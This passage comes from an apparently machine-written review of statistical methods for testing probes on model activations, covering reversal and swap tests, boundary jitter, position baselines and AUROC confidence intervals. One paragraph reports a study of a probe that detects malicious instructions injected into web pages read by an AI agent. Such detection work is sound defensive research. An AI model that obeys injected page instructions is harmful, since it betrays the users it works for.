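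The next table shows how this helps. Suppose that within each class, the two parts are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The gaps are the differences between the class means. The original AUROC is the same in every row.

| Symmetric gap | Antisymmetric gap | Original AUROC | Reversed AUROC | Symmetric part alone | Antisymmetric part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
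| 1.5 | 0 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.856 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.773 | 0.599 | 0.760 | 0.638 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.773 | 0.500 | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.773 | 0.401 | 0.638 | 0.760 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.773 | 0.227 | 0.500 | 0.856 |

In the first row, the antisymmetric part is only noise, so removing it improves the score. The second row shows that a probe can use direction and still score above 0.5 on reversed windows. In the middle row, the reversed AUROC is exactly 0.5 even though both parts carry information about the label.

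The symmetric part can still depend on order, because it can include adjacency and smoothness. Only a shuffle or an order-blind baseline can separate these from the contents. The antisymmetric part can be large without helping to separate the classes. If the signal rises by the same amount in both classes, reversal changes every score, but the antisymmetric part has an AUROC of 0.5. The split into symmetric and antisymmetric parts should use the probe's raw score, because converting scores to probabilities can change how the two parts rank the windows.

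### A related split for pairs of replies

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) used the same arithmetic on a different problem. A small evaluator network took a language model's activations for two replies to the same request and predicted which reply a person had preferred. Kirin swapped the two replies instead of reversing time.

The evaluator was right on 94.9% of 8,552 test pairs when the preferred reply always came first. When Kirin put the preferred reply second, accuracy fell to 19.2%. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator chose the first reply in both arrangements.

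For a preferred reply c and a rejected reply r, Kirin defines the content part as (s(c,r) − s(r,c))/2 and the order part as (s(c,r) + s(r,c))/2. The content part is antisymmetric because swapping the replies also changes which position holds the correct answer. Reversing a window in time does not change its label, so in that case information from the contents belongs to the symmetric part.

The content part alone was right on 64.7% of pairs. The order part was 1.5 times as large on average and mostly reflected a preference for the first reply. If each pair had been shown in a random order, accuracy would have been only 57.1%, because the order part would still have added errors.

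An earlier version of the study included a swap test but missed this problem. It found a correlation of -0.94 between the scores in the two orders and treated this as a sign that the evaluator was working properly. Adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation, so the correlation could not reveal the constant preference for the first reply. For the same reason, a strong negative correlation between original and reversed scores is a poor substitute for scoring the two parts separately.

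### Video probes that change their answer

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RESUME*, tested reversal on video with probes that had no trained weights. A frozen vision model turned each of 8 or 16 frames into a vector. Each probe summarised these vectors and compared the summary with the possible answers to a question. For 200 questions about which event came first, the researchers reversed the clip and checked whether the probe's answer changed.

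| Summary of the frames | Answers changed, 8 frames | Answers changed, 16 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Static pooling: average frame and the two end frames | 0% | 0% |
| Mean, spread and largest size of the successive differences | 68% | 71% |
| Differences weighted by their place in time | 80% | 79% |
| Differences with weights that shrink over time | 86% | 75% |

Reversing the frames cannot change static pooling's score, because the average stays the same and the probe treats the first and last frames alike. The measured change was exactly zero for both vision models tested.

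The second probe ignores the order of the differences between successive frames, yet reversing the clips changed its answer on about 70% of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mean difference, which depends only on the first and last frames because the intermediate ones cancel. Reversal flips the sign of the mean difference but leaves the other two statistics unchanged. The changed answers therefore come from the net change between the first and last frames, not from the frames in between.

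The researchers present the time-weighted probes as sensitive to order, but the version with linear weights also simplifies. If z₁, z₂, …, z_T are the frame vectors, then

1(z₂ − z₁) + 2(z₃ − z₂) + … + (T − 1)(z_T − z_{T−1}) = T(z_T − average frame).

Rearranging the other frames makes no difference once the last frame is fixed, so the 79–80% result shows only that the answer depends on which frame comes last. The version with shrinking weights does respond to the order of the intermediate frames, and it changed its answer on 75–86% of clips.

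These percentages do not measure how often the probes were right. Two unrelated guesses will differ 75% of the time if a question has four possible answers, and 80% if it has five. Zhang and colleagues could not use accuracy to test for order, because the text vectors for "A, and then B" and "B, and then A" were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.98 to 0.99). The experiment shows that reversal changes the summaries, but not that the probes can tell which event came first.

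### A retrieval gain that depended on direction

In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) linked reversal to correct answers. They trained a model to match video clips with descriptions of actions. For each description, the model ranked clips of that action and of its opposite. The score was mean average precision, so random ranking would give about 50% if the two actions had equal numbers of clips.

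Training raised the model's score from 61.7 to 72.4 on CiA-Charades and from 62.7 to 75.3 on CiA-EPIC, two collections of clips it had not seen in training. When the researchers shuffled the frames, the trained model scored 52.0 and 57.3, almost the same as the untrained model's 52.5 and 56.7. The gain from training therefore depended on coherent frame order, but shuffling does not show whether the frames also had to run forward.

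The researchers therefore reversed the test clips and kept the original descriptions and labels. They reported scores for several versions of the model with different training losses:

| Training method | Charades, original | Charades, reversed | EPIC, original | EPIC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss for pairs of original and reversed clips | 67.3 | 42.7 | 69.4 | 48.4 |
| Stronger penalty for matching reversed or shuffled clips | 71.2 | 40.8 | 73.4 | 47.0 |
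| Extra loss that aligns differences between clips with differences between descriptions | 73.4 | 39.5 | 76.7 | 45.8 |

The versions that did better on the original clips did worse on the reversed ones, and all the reversed scores were well below the main model's scores on shuffled frames. A model that simply could not identify the action in a reversed clip would score close to the shuffled result, so the lower scores suggest that the models often classified a reversed clip as the opposite action.

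Oyama and colleagues split the gain from training into two parts, a and b. The gain is a + b on original clips and a − b on reversed clips, so b is the part that changes sign when the clips are reversed. For the main model, b made up 77% of the gain on original clips for Charades and 78% for EPIC. Those shares imply that training lowered the scores on reversed clips by about 6 and 7 points, respectively.

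On a third benchmark, SSv2-Template, b made up only 29% of the gain. The total gain there was much larger, at 29.5 points, partly because the test descriptions had also appeared in training. b was therefore still about 8.6 points, compared with 8.2 on Charades and 9.8 on EPIC. These points are not directly comparable because the benchmarks use different measures, but a low percentage does not necessarily mean that direction had a small effect.

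The researchers describe *a* as independent of order, but the formula shows only that it survives reversal. On Charades and EPIC, *a* was about 2.5 and 2.8 points respectively, while almost none of the gain survived shuffling. The small part that survives reversal but not shuffling may come from adjacency or smooth motion, but shuffling frames also gives the model unusual input, which could explain the loss instead.

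The researchers also tested whether the model was just recognising how an action ended. They showed a version with a weaker form of the alignment loss only half of each clip, repeating every frame to keep the length the same. On Charades, the model kept 5.4 points of an 8.2-point gain with the first half and 1.2 points with the second. On EPIC, it kept 6.8 points of a 10.1-point gain with the first half and 4.8 with the second. The final state therefore does not explain most of the improvement on Charades, but the evidence from EPIC is less clear.

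### Reading backwards does not reveal the direction of a process

Instead of reversing windows, a researcher can compare networks that read the same sequence in different directions. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* did this on RAGTruth, averaging over ten training runs:

| Network | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reads forwards | 0.802 | 0.217 |
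| Reads backwards | 0.817 | 0.223 |
| Reads in both directions | 0.840 | 0.282 |

The paper attributes the backward network's advantage to redundancy in the input features. Many of these features are running averages, totals or changes calculated from earlier words, so the forward network receives this information twice, once through the features and once by reading the earlier words. The backward network gets a summary of the earlier words from the features and reads the later words itself. Its advantage is therefore not enough to show that the evidence for a hallucination lies mainly in the words that follow it.

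The paper also models the labels as a chain in which each word's label depends only on the previous label. With only two labels, such a chain looks statistically the same in reverse, because it must enter hallucinated passages as often as it leaves them. About 94.2% of words are supported by the source, and 0.6% of these are followed by a hallucinated word. The other 5.8% are hallucinated, and 9.8% of these are followed by a supported word. Each kind of change therefore occurs at about 0.57% of positions.

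Real hallucinations may still have a direction that this simple model misses. A researcher could test for one by removing the running features or calculating matching versions from the later words, then comparing the forward and backward networks again.

Activations from a left-to-right language model pose a similar problem, because each vector can carry information about earlier tokens but not later ones. A probe that reads the vectors backwards may therefore have an advantage even if the labelled process has no direction. Reversing stored activations doesn't remove this asymmetry, since each vector still reflects the text that originally came before it.

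## Does the result depend on where the event boundary was drawn?

Offsets are measured from the event boundary, so an error in the boundary moves the whole window. If the boundary is too late, a window meant to end before the event includes the event's first tokens. A probe can then score well by recognising an event that has already begun, even though the result looks like a prediction.

### How researchers set the boundary

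A researcher can have people or a judge model (a language model that reads and labels text) mark where each event begins. Simpler methods split the text at delimiters such as line breaks, or search for keywords such as "wait". Splitting at line breaks misplaces the boundary when an event starts in the middle of a line, and a keyword search misses any part of the event that comes before the keyword.

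In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied overthinking, in which a reasoning model keeps checking or repeating its work after it has solved a problem. They used GPT-4o to judge the answer to each solution attempt in a response, and put the boundary at the end of the first correct attempt. That can be later than the token at which the model reached the answer.

Annotators also follow different conventions. In *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of labels for 870 questions about when an event happens in a video. The rankings of nine models under the two sets correlated at only 0.15. Much of the disagreement was about interval length. When the researchers made every interval predicted by the model TimeLens-8B eight seconds long, without moving its centre, the model's accuracy under the original labels rose from 41.7% to 67.8%.

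### How a late boundary leaks the event

Suppose a probe has to predict when a model is about to correct itself, and the correction reads "Wait, that is wrong". If the judge model marks the correction as starting at "that", the comma is at offset -1 and "Wait" is at offset -2. Both are then inside a window that should contain only text from before the correction.

A simple case shows how much a late boundary can affect the result. Suppose that one distinctive token opens each event and nothing before it carries any signal. The boundary is correct in 50% of the positive examples, one token late in 30% and two tokens late in 20%. The window covers offsets -8 to -1, and the negative windows never contain the distinctive token.

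The token is then at offset -1 in 30% of the positive windows and at offset -2 in another 20%. The best single offset has an AUROC of 0.65, while a probe that sums the whole window scores 0.75. The 0.10 gain comes entirely from labelling errors.

An order-blind baseline would also score 0.75 here, so this leak adds nothing to the order gain. A leak of several tokens could increase the gain, because the tokens that open an event often come in a typical order.

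If every boundary is exactly one token late, the distinctive token is always at offset -1. The best single-offset probe and the window probe then both score 1.0, so the gain is zero even though the leak is complete. The two scores are therefore worth checking as well as the gain.

### The jitter procedure

Boundary jitter shifts the event boundary and repeats the comparison between the sequence probe and the best single offset. Negative shifts move the boundary earlier, and positive shifts move it later.

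1. Check a sample of boundaries by hand and choose a maximum shift, J, that is larger than the usual error.
2. Keep only the examples whose windows fit inside the text at every shift from -J to +J, so that the examples and the share of positives stay the same. Move the negative windows too.
3. Score the already trained probes on the test windows at each shift, without changing their weights.
4. Retrain both probes at each shift, and choose the baseline's offset again on validation data.
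5. Plot both scores, and the gain of the sequence probe over the best single offset, against the shift.

In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) trained with and without shifted windows. For training with shifts, they rejected a trial if an artefact appeared anywhere a shifted window could reach. This kept artefacts out of the shifted windows but left slightly fewer trials than in training without shifts. Applying the wider check to both conditions would have kept the trials identical.

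The third and fourth steps measure different things. Suppose the whole signal is at offset -3. Moving the boundary one step later puts the signal at offset -4. A fixed linear probe still reads offset -3, so its score falls to 0.5, while a retrained probe learns the new offset and keeps its score. Testing the fixed probe therefore measures how closely it depends on the alignment, while retraining shows which stretch of the text holds the information.

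### What the curves look like

The next table compares the leak described above with a gradual signal. In the gradual case, the gap between the classes is 0.5 standard deviations at offset -1 and shrinks by 10% with each step back. The noise is independent at every position. The scores are AUROCs for retrained probes.

| Shift | Leak, best single offset | Leak, window | Gradual signal, best single offset | Gradual signal, window |
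|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.638 | 0.768 |
| -1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.745 |
| -2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.613 | 0.723 |
| -4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.685 |

With the gradual signal, the window's gain declines slowly, from 0.130 to 0.093 after four steps. With the leak, it drops from 0.10 to zero when the window moves one step earlier.

Moving the boundary later should raise the scores, because the event enters the window. In the leak example, a shift of +1 puts the distinctive token in every positive window, so the window probe's score rises from 0.75 to 1.0. The size of the rise shows how strong the event's own signal is. If the event is easy to recognise but the score doesn't rise, the event may already have been inside the window before the shift.

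A collapse at a shift of -1 suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. The two leak columns would be unchanged if every boundary were correct and a distinctive token really did come shortly before the event, at offset -1 in 30% of positives and offset -2 in 20%. Such precise timing is likely in language models because a model chooses each token using the activations at the position before it, so the vector at offset -1 can reveal the event's first token even when the boundary is correct.

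Excluding the positions just before the event helps to separate these explanations. If no boundary is more than two tokens late, removing offsets -1 and -2 from both probes keeps the event out of the window. With the remaining six offsets, the gradual signal still gives a gain of 0.098 (0.711 against 0.613), which leakage through the boundary cannot explain.

If the gain disappears with the gap, the result is inconclusive, because the gap would remove a brief genuine signal as well as a leak. The researcher can then re-mark some boundaries by hand, without seeing the probe's scores, and test the probe without a gap on the examples whose boundaries are confirmed. If the gain remains on those examples, it comes from precise timing.

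### Moving the boundaries of events in video

Jin and colleagues used boundary jitter to check a result about video models that answer questions about when an event happens. They had tested whether training makes the answers depend more on the event's own frames. They blacked out those frames and measured the drop in the probability the model gave to the correct interval. They then subtracted the drop caused by blacking out the same number of frames elsewhere in the video.

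The table shows how much training changed this difference, in nats per token (a unit of log-probability). Two of the models were trained with an objective that rewards dependence on the event's frames, and the third with ordinary fine-tuning. Each move is 10% of the event's length, which is about two input frames for a 10.5-second event.

| Frames blacked out | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, new objective | TimeZero, new objective | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning |
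|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated interval | 1.62 | 1.40 | -0.09 |
| Both ends moved inward | 1.10 | 1.06 | -0.05 |
| Both ends moved outward | 1.74 | 1.53 | -0.10 |
| Whole interval moved earlier | 1.52 | 1.27 | -0.12 |
| Whole interval moved later | 1.28 | 1.27 | -0.04 |

The researchers counted only values above 0.23 as effects, because two training runs of the same recipe could differ by up to about that much. Moving the event boundaries never changed which models showed an effect. Moving them inward lowered the values most, which makes sense because it left part of the event visible.

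They also moved the blacked-out frames by a whole event length on 600 other questions. For the first model, the effect was 1.50 when the blacked-out frames covered the event, 0.03 when they fell just before it and -0.01 when they fell just after it. The result therefore holds despite small boundary errors but disappears when the blacked-out frames no longer contain the event.

This was not a probe study, and its jitter corresponds to the fixed version of the procedure. The models and the interval they had to score stayed the same, and only the blacked-out frames moved. The researchers did not remeasure how much two training runs differ under each move, so the 0.23 threshold is only approximate for the moved intervals.

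### Moving boundaries together or one by one

Shifting every event boundary by the same amount keeps the examples aligned with one another. Random jitter shifts each boundary by a different amount, which blurs any signal tied to a particular offset, so it can lower a probe's score even if the original boundaries were correct.

Random jitter can also make a window look more useful than it is. Suppose the whole signal is at offset -3, where the classes differ by 1.5 standard deviations, and the noise is independent. The researcher retrains both probes after moving the boundaries. The window probe in the jittered rows adds up the values at the offsets where the signal can now be.

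| Boundaries | Best single offset | Window | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, or all shifted by one | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0 |
| Each moved at random by up to one step | 0.619 | 0.730 | 0.111 |
| Each moved at random by up to two steps | 0.571 | 0.682 | 0.111 |

The window probe outperforms the best single-offset probe because the informative position now varies between examples. Errors in the original boundary labels also cause this variation, so the gain can mean that the boundaries are noisy. Comparing the sequence probe with an order-blind one helps to detect such errors.

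Marquardt and colleagues tested random shifts while decoding words from EEG. One participant read stories word by word for about 49 hours, and the researchers trained a network to match short windows of EEG to the words. They measured how often the correct word was among the network's top ten predictions, then subtracted the accuracy they got after shuffling the predictions.

Randomly shifting each training window by up to 50 milliseconds reduced this gain by 13%, from 8.3 to 7.2 percentage points. Shifts of up to 100 milliseconds reduced it by 39%, from 8.4 to 5.1 points. The evaluation windows were not shifted. The useful activity may be closely tied to the moment a word appears, in which case the shifts would have blurred it. The network may also have failed to learn that a shifted signal means the same word. All the scores come from the validation data that the researchers used to pick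 the best point in training, so the gains are probably too high.

Aligning the windows to the start, middle or end of each word gave gains of 6.8, 6.9 and 6.5 points. This is only weak evidence that a uniform shift does no harm. Most windows were about as long as a word stayed on screen, so the three alignments covered mostly the same stretch of EEG.

Whether real labelling errors resemble a uniform shift or random jitter is something researchers can measure. Cohen, Netzer and Habi (2026), in *Low-Latency State Space Voice Activity Detection with Robust Onset Time Evaluation*, did this for detectors that recognise when speech begins. They wrote each label as

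labelled onset = true onset + error,

and estimated how the errors were distributed. They began by treating all errors within a fixed range as equally likely. They then used the scores of a trusted detector to work out the probable error of each label, averaged the results into a new distribution, and repeated this five times.

The labels were early by an average of 70 milliseconds in LibriSpeech and 136 milliseconds in AVA-Speech, two collections of recordings. The researchers checked these estimates by marking 100 onsets in each collection by hand, and the estimated averages were within 5 and 13 milliseconds of the hand-marked ones. The errors clustered around their average, so shifting every label in a collection by the same amount could correct most of the error.

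The correction can be larger than the delay being measured. The researchers' own detector had an average delay of 39 milliseconds on LibriSpeech after the correction, which implies 109 milliseconds against the original labels. Early labels like these are fairly safe for a probe that reads windows before an event, because the windows miss the last moments before the event but don't include any of the event itself.

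Jittering times to test a result is an older method in neuroscience, where researchers use it to study synchrony between neurons. They move each recorded spike by a small random amount, for example up to five milliseconds, and recount how often two neurons fire together. Repeating this many times shows how much synchrony to expect from slower changes in firing rate, which the jitter leaves almost intact. If the real count is higher than nearly all the jittered ones, the neurons are coordinated on a finer timescale than the jitter. Boundary jitter moves the window around the events instead of the events themselves, but in both methods the size of the shift sets the timescale being tested.

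### Where to put the negative windows

A positive window ends at an event, but a negative window has no event, so the researcher has to choose where it ends. A careless choice lets the probe use position to tell the two apart. Suppose every text has 200 tokens, events are equally likely anywhere in the second half, and negative windows end at random tokens throughout the text. A classifier that simply scores later windows higher has an AUROC of 0.75, because half of the negatives end in the first half of the text and always rank below the positives, while the rest rank below them half of the time.

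Activations can reveal a token's position, so a probe can use position as a shortcut without receiving it as an input. To prevent this, the researcher can place negative windows the same way as positive ones. If an event begins at token 140, the negative window can end just before token 140 in another text. If events always begin after a full stop, the negative boundaries should follow a full stop too. Windows at the same token can still differ in how close they are to the end of the text, so it helps to match text lengths as well.

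A position-only baseline checks whether the matching worked. This classifier receives the window's token number and distance from the end of the text, but no activations. If it scores above chance, the sequence probe has to beat it by a clear margin.

Such baselines can be strong. In the video task, always answering "the first ten seconds" was about two thirds as accurate as one of the models Jin and colleagues tested. One version of the EEG network kept 2.7 points of its 7.8-point gain when all the EEG was hidden, because it knew each word's place in the recording. Marquardt and colleagues also kept every EEG window the same length. Longer words stayed on screen longer, so a window that matched the display time would have revealed the word's length.

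### Position controls in studies of reasoning

In the overthinking study, Wang and colleagues took the 20 tokens on either side of each boundary in 61 responses to mathematics problems. A linear probe that read one token's activations distinguished the two sides with an AUROC of 0.928. A position-only classifier performed at chance.

The sampling explains much of that second result. Tokens after the boundary are on average only 20 positions later than tokens before it, while the boundaries can be far apart. If the boundaries were spread evenly over 2,000 tokens, a position-only classifier would score about 0.51. Taking both classes from around the same boundary is therefore a good way to balance position.

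The researchers also averaged the probe's scores around the boundaries. The average rose at the true boundaries but stayed flat when they permuted the alignment. This rules out a score that merely drifts upwards through every response, but the probe could still be responding to the end of any solution, right or wrong. They therefore compared correct endings with incorrect ones that used similar closing phrases. The probe's average score was 0.80 after correct endings and 0.36 after incorrect ones.

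The attempt number was another possible shortcut. In the paper's training data for the full detector, the first attempt was correct in 273 of 284 responses, so a rule that always put the boundary after the first attempt would have been right 96% of the time without checking any answers. In 11 responses where a wrong attempt came before a correct one, a probe trained to separate correct from incorrect endings still had an AUROC of 0.85, although the sample is small.

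In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a state succeeds if inserting it into a run without a chain of thought makes the model answer correctly. Earlier states succeed more often, which creates a different position problem. The table includes the paper's within-position control, which shuffles labels only among states at the same position.

| Probe trained on | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
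|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |

The values are AUROCs averaged over 25 tasks. The second row shows that differences in success rate between positions explain little of the real probes' performance. The third row comes from a control that a probe can solve only by recognising a state's position, so the activations carry some position information.

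The real probes beat the within-position control on every task for both models, though Qwen's margin on one task was only 0.042. However, each question supplies only one state at each position, so two states at the same position always come from different questions. A probe could separate them by detecting which question is easier for the model.

Length can also be a shortcut, especially when the task is to find where an event happens. For a ten-step reasoning trace, for example, a rule can always guess the step where traces of that length most often go wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, no single probe tested located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on trace length.

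A probe can have an AUROC well above 0.5 and still fail this test. AUROC compares steps across all traces, while locating a failure requires the right step to score highest within its own trace. A probe whose score rises towards the end of every trace may rank steps fairly well overall but pick the last step each time.

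## When is a small gain in AUROC or PR-AUC larger than noise?

Many of the gains that researchers attribute to temporal structure are between 0.01 and 0.05. A different test set, random seed or shuffle can change a score by that much, so these gains are hard to interpret without an estimate of the noise.

### The standard error of an AUROC

The standard error of a score describes how far the measured value typically falls from the value that unlimited test data would give. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC, A, measured on n₁ positives and n₀ negatives:

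SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A).

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on 50 positives and 450 negatives. Q₁ is then 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.19, 1.84 and 36.08, which add up to 38.11. Dividing by 22,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.041. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.67 to 0.83.

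The last term is by far the largest because positives are scarce. Doubling the negatives to 900 barely changes the standard error, but doubling the positives to 100 lowers it to 0.030.

### Comparing two probes on the same examples

Two probes tested on the same examples tend to make related errors. An unusually hard positive lowers both AUROCs, so part of the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. If each AUROC has standard error s and the two estimates have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

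s × √(2(1 − r)).

| Correlation between the two AUROCs | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 0.98 | 0.008 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a gain of 0.02 is about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from -0.016 to 0.056. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 3.4 times as much test data, roughly 170 positives and 1,520 negatives. With a correlation of 0.98, the same gain would be about 2.4 standard errors. The two probes' separate confidence intervals would still overlap almost completely, so overlap is a poor test of whether two probes differ.

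The correlation has to be estimated from the data. A method that Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson published in 1988 accounts for it automatically. For each probe, the researcher calculates the share of negatives that each positive outscores and the share of positives that outscore each negative. The researcher then subtracts one probe's shares from the other's, example by example. The squared standard error of the gain is the variance of these differences among positives divided by n₁, plus their variance among negatives divided by n₀.

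A paired bootstrap works for any metric, including average precision, which DeLong's method does not cover. The researcher samples examples from the test set with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, then scores both probes on it. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the differences between the two probes' scores form a 95% confidence interval for the gain.

### Resampling whole conversations

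DeLong's method and the simple bootstrap both assume that test examples are independent. Tokens from one conversation share a topic, a style and often a label, so 20,000 tokens from 100 conversations provide much less evidence than 20,000 unrelated tokens.

Survey statistics has a formula for the size of this effect. If each conversation has m tokens and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the tokens were independent. With 200 tokens per conversation and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 11, so the true standard error is about 3.3 times the one calculated by assuming independence. The exact factor is different for AUROC, but the calculated standard error is still too small if tokens are treated as independent.

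The remedy is to resample whole conversations in the bootstrap, so a conversation drawn twice contributes all its tokens twice.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) uses this method for a probe that detects malicious instructions in the web pages an AI agent reads. The test set had about 200 clean steps and 20 steps with an injected instruction, but these steps came from only 20 sequences of actions. For instructions hidden in a page's underlying text, the AUROC was 0.705, with an interval from 0.600 to 0.818. The researchers note that this interval covers only variation between test sequences, not variation from training the probe or dividing the data.

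Pairing examples can also reveal a difference that AUROC understates. In another test, Li and colleagues made two versions of each screenshot, with a malicious instruction in the banner of one and a harmless instruction in the same banner of the other. The AUROC was 0.718, but the malicious version scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. AUROC also compares banners on different screenshots, so differences between screenshots add noise.

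The choice of unit can change the score itself as well as its standard error. In the RAGTruth study, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, the BiGRU had an AUROC of 0.840 when scored by token but 0.795 when scored by example. The paper notes that the token-level figure treats tokens from the same text as independent, which inflates the effective sample size. That would make a confidence interval too narrow but wouldn't raise the AUROC. The token-level score also gives more weight to longer texts and compares tokens from different texts, and either could contribute to the gap.

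### Test examples, training seeds and shuffles

An order gain varies with the test examples, with the random seeds used in training and with the shuffles in the control. If these sources are independent, their variances add up:

SE² = σ²(test) + σ²(seed)/S + σ²(shuffle)/B,

where S is the number of seeds and B the number of shuffles. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.018 for the test set, 0.010 for seeds and 0.012 for shuffles.

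| Seeds | Shuffles | Standard error of the order gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.018 |

More seeds and shuffles reduce the standard error at first, but only more test data can bring it below 0.018. A test based only on the variation between ten seeds would give a standard error of 0.003, so a gain of 0.02 would look like six standard errors.

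The RAGTruth study trains each model with ten seeds and tests its gains with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten per-seed differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. If all ten have the same sign, the two-sided p-value is at its minimum of 2/1,024, or about 0.002, whether the average gain is 0.05 or 0.0005. The paper gives this minimum but reports p = 0.001 for the order gain, which matches a one-sided test.

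Given these p-values, the gain is likely to recur with new seeds on the same 2,700 test texts. An order gain of 0.049 may well hold for other texts too, but testing that requires resampling the texts.

The reverse problem is an interval that covers the test examples but not the control. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) had a judge model rate each step an AI agent took in simulated household tasks. Zhang then compared the ratings with a measure of how much each step mattered, found by rerunning the task with the original action and with alternatives. The median rank correlation was 0.114 across 32 runs. A test against 10,000 random rearrangements of the ratings gave p = 0.0024 after correction for testing two types of score.

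A second analysis used one stored shuffle per run and subtracted the shuffled correlation from the real one. The median difference was 0.026, with an interval from -0.029 to 0.266. This interval comes from resampling the runs while keeping each run's shuffle fixed, so it doesn't show how much a different shuffle would have changed the result. The single shuffle may not be why the two analyses reached different conclusions, because, as Zhang notes, they also differ in their statistics, null hypotheses and the set of ratings that was shuffled.

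The other type of score had a p-value of about 0.31 in the first test. As Zhang notes, one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two scores differ. Likewise, if a sequence probe is significantly better than chance and a baseline is not, the researcher still has to test the difference between them.

A bootstrap can account for variation across both participants and training seeds. In *Correspondence Is Not Transfer*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to match cough recordings with information about the participants. They compared correct matches with a control that shuffled this information among people of the same sex and disease status. In each bootstrap draw, they resampled both the participants and the five training seeds, keeping the two versions of the model paired.

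On the main dataset, correct matching changed the AUROC for detecting disease by -0.0003, 0.0009 and 0.013 for three audio models. All three intervals included zero, but the third model's ran from -0.002 to 0.029. He and colleagues do not claim that correct matching has no effect, because the data are still compatible with a modest benefit.

### Why AUROC and PR-AUC can disagree

Suppose a test set has two positives and 98 negatives. The table shows three ways a probe might rank the positives.

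| Ranks of the two positives | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 50 | 0.755 | 0.52 |
| 2 and 50 | 0.750 | 0.27 |
| 5 and 30 | 0.837 | 0.13 |

In the first row, the top positive outscores all 98 negatives and the other outscores 50, so the AUROC is 148/196. The precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/50 at rank 50, so the average precision is 0.52. Moving the top positive down one place lowers the AUROC by 0.005 but almost halves the average precision. Average precision can therefore be very noisy when there are few positives.

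Suppose the first row is a baseline and the third is a sequence probe. The sequence probe gains 0.082 in AUROC because it moves the lower positive from rank 50 to rank 30. But it also moves the other positive from rank 1 to rank 5, which is worse for someone who reviews only the top few items. When the metrics disagree like this, neither probe is better throughout the ranking, so the researcher should specify where the gain occurs. The researcher should also choose the main metric in advance, because reporting whichever one improves makes a chance gain more likely.

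The RAGTruth results contain a mild case of this. Two individual features from the model that checks whether the source supports a sentence have almost the same AUROC, 0.639 and 0.641, but their average precision is 0.087 and 0.066. The feature with the slightly lower AUROC is therefore clearly better at the top of the ranking.

PR-AUC also depends on how many negatives the test set contains. Suppose a threshold flags 50% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. Its precision is 0.91 if positives make up 50% of the test set, 0.53 if they make up 10%, and 0.09 if they make up 1%. Randomly discarding negatives therefore raises PR-AUC even though the probe hasn't improved, while AUROC stays the same on average.

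A probe that reads eight positions cannot score examples with fewer than eight positions before the boundary, but a single-offset probe may be able to. If the researcher drops those examples only for the eight-position probe, the two PR-AUCs are not comparable, because the share of positives may differ between the two sets of examples.

In the RAGTruth study, training and testing the BiGRU only on texts from open models lowered its AUROC from 0.840 to 0.819 but raised its average precision from 0.282 to 0.298. The smaller set leaves out GPT-4, which hallucinates less often according to the paper, so that set probably has a larger share of positives.

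The share of positives only approximates chance-level average precision, which is higher in small samples. With two positives among 100 items, random rankings average 0.061 instead of 0.02. With 50 among 500, they average 0.110 instead of 0.10. Shuffling the labels many times gives the chance level for a particular test set. A bootstrap can keep the share of positives fixed by resampling positives and negatives separately. With grouped data, the researcher can resample conversations with an event separately from those without one.

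### An audit in which every gain was false

If the two probes were not trained equally well, a paired test can also find a significant difference that reflects their training rather than the information available to them. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, using data in which the true gain was zero.

Two probes predicted whether an image classifier had given the right answer. One used the classifier's outputs, such as its confidence, and the other also used routing signals, which describe internal choices such as which subnetwork processes each part of an image. The researchers kept the real outputs and routing signals but replaced the correctness labels, so that routing gave no information about the labels beyond what confidence gave. They fitted a formula on half of the data to predict correctness from confidence alone,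 then used its probabilities to draw random labels for the other half.

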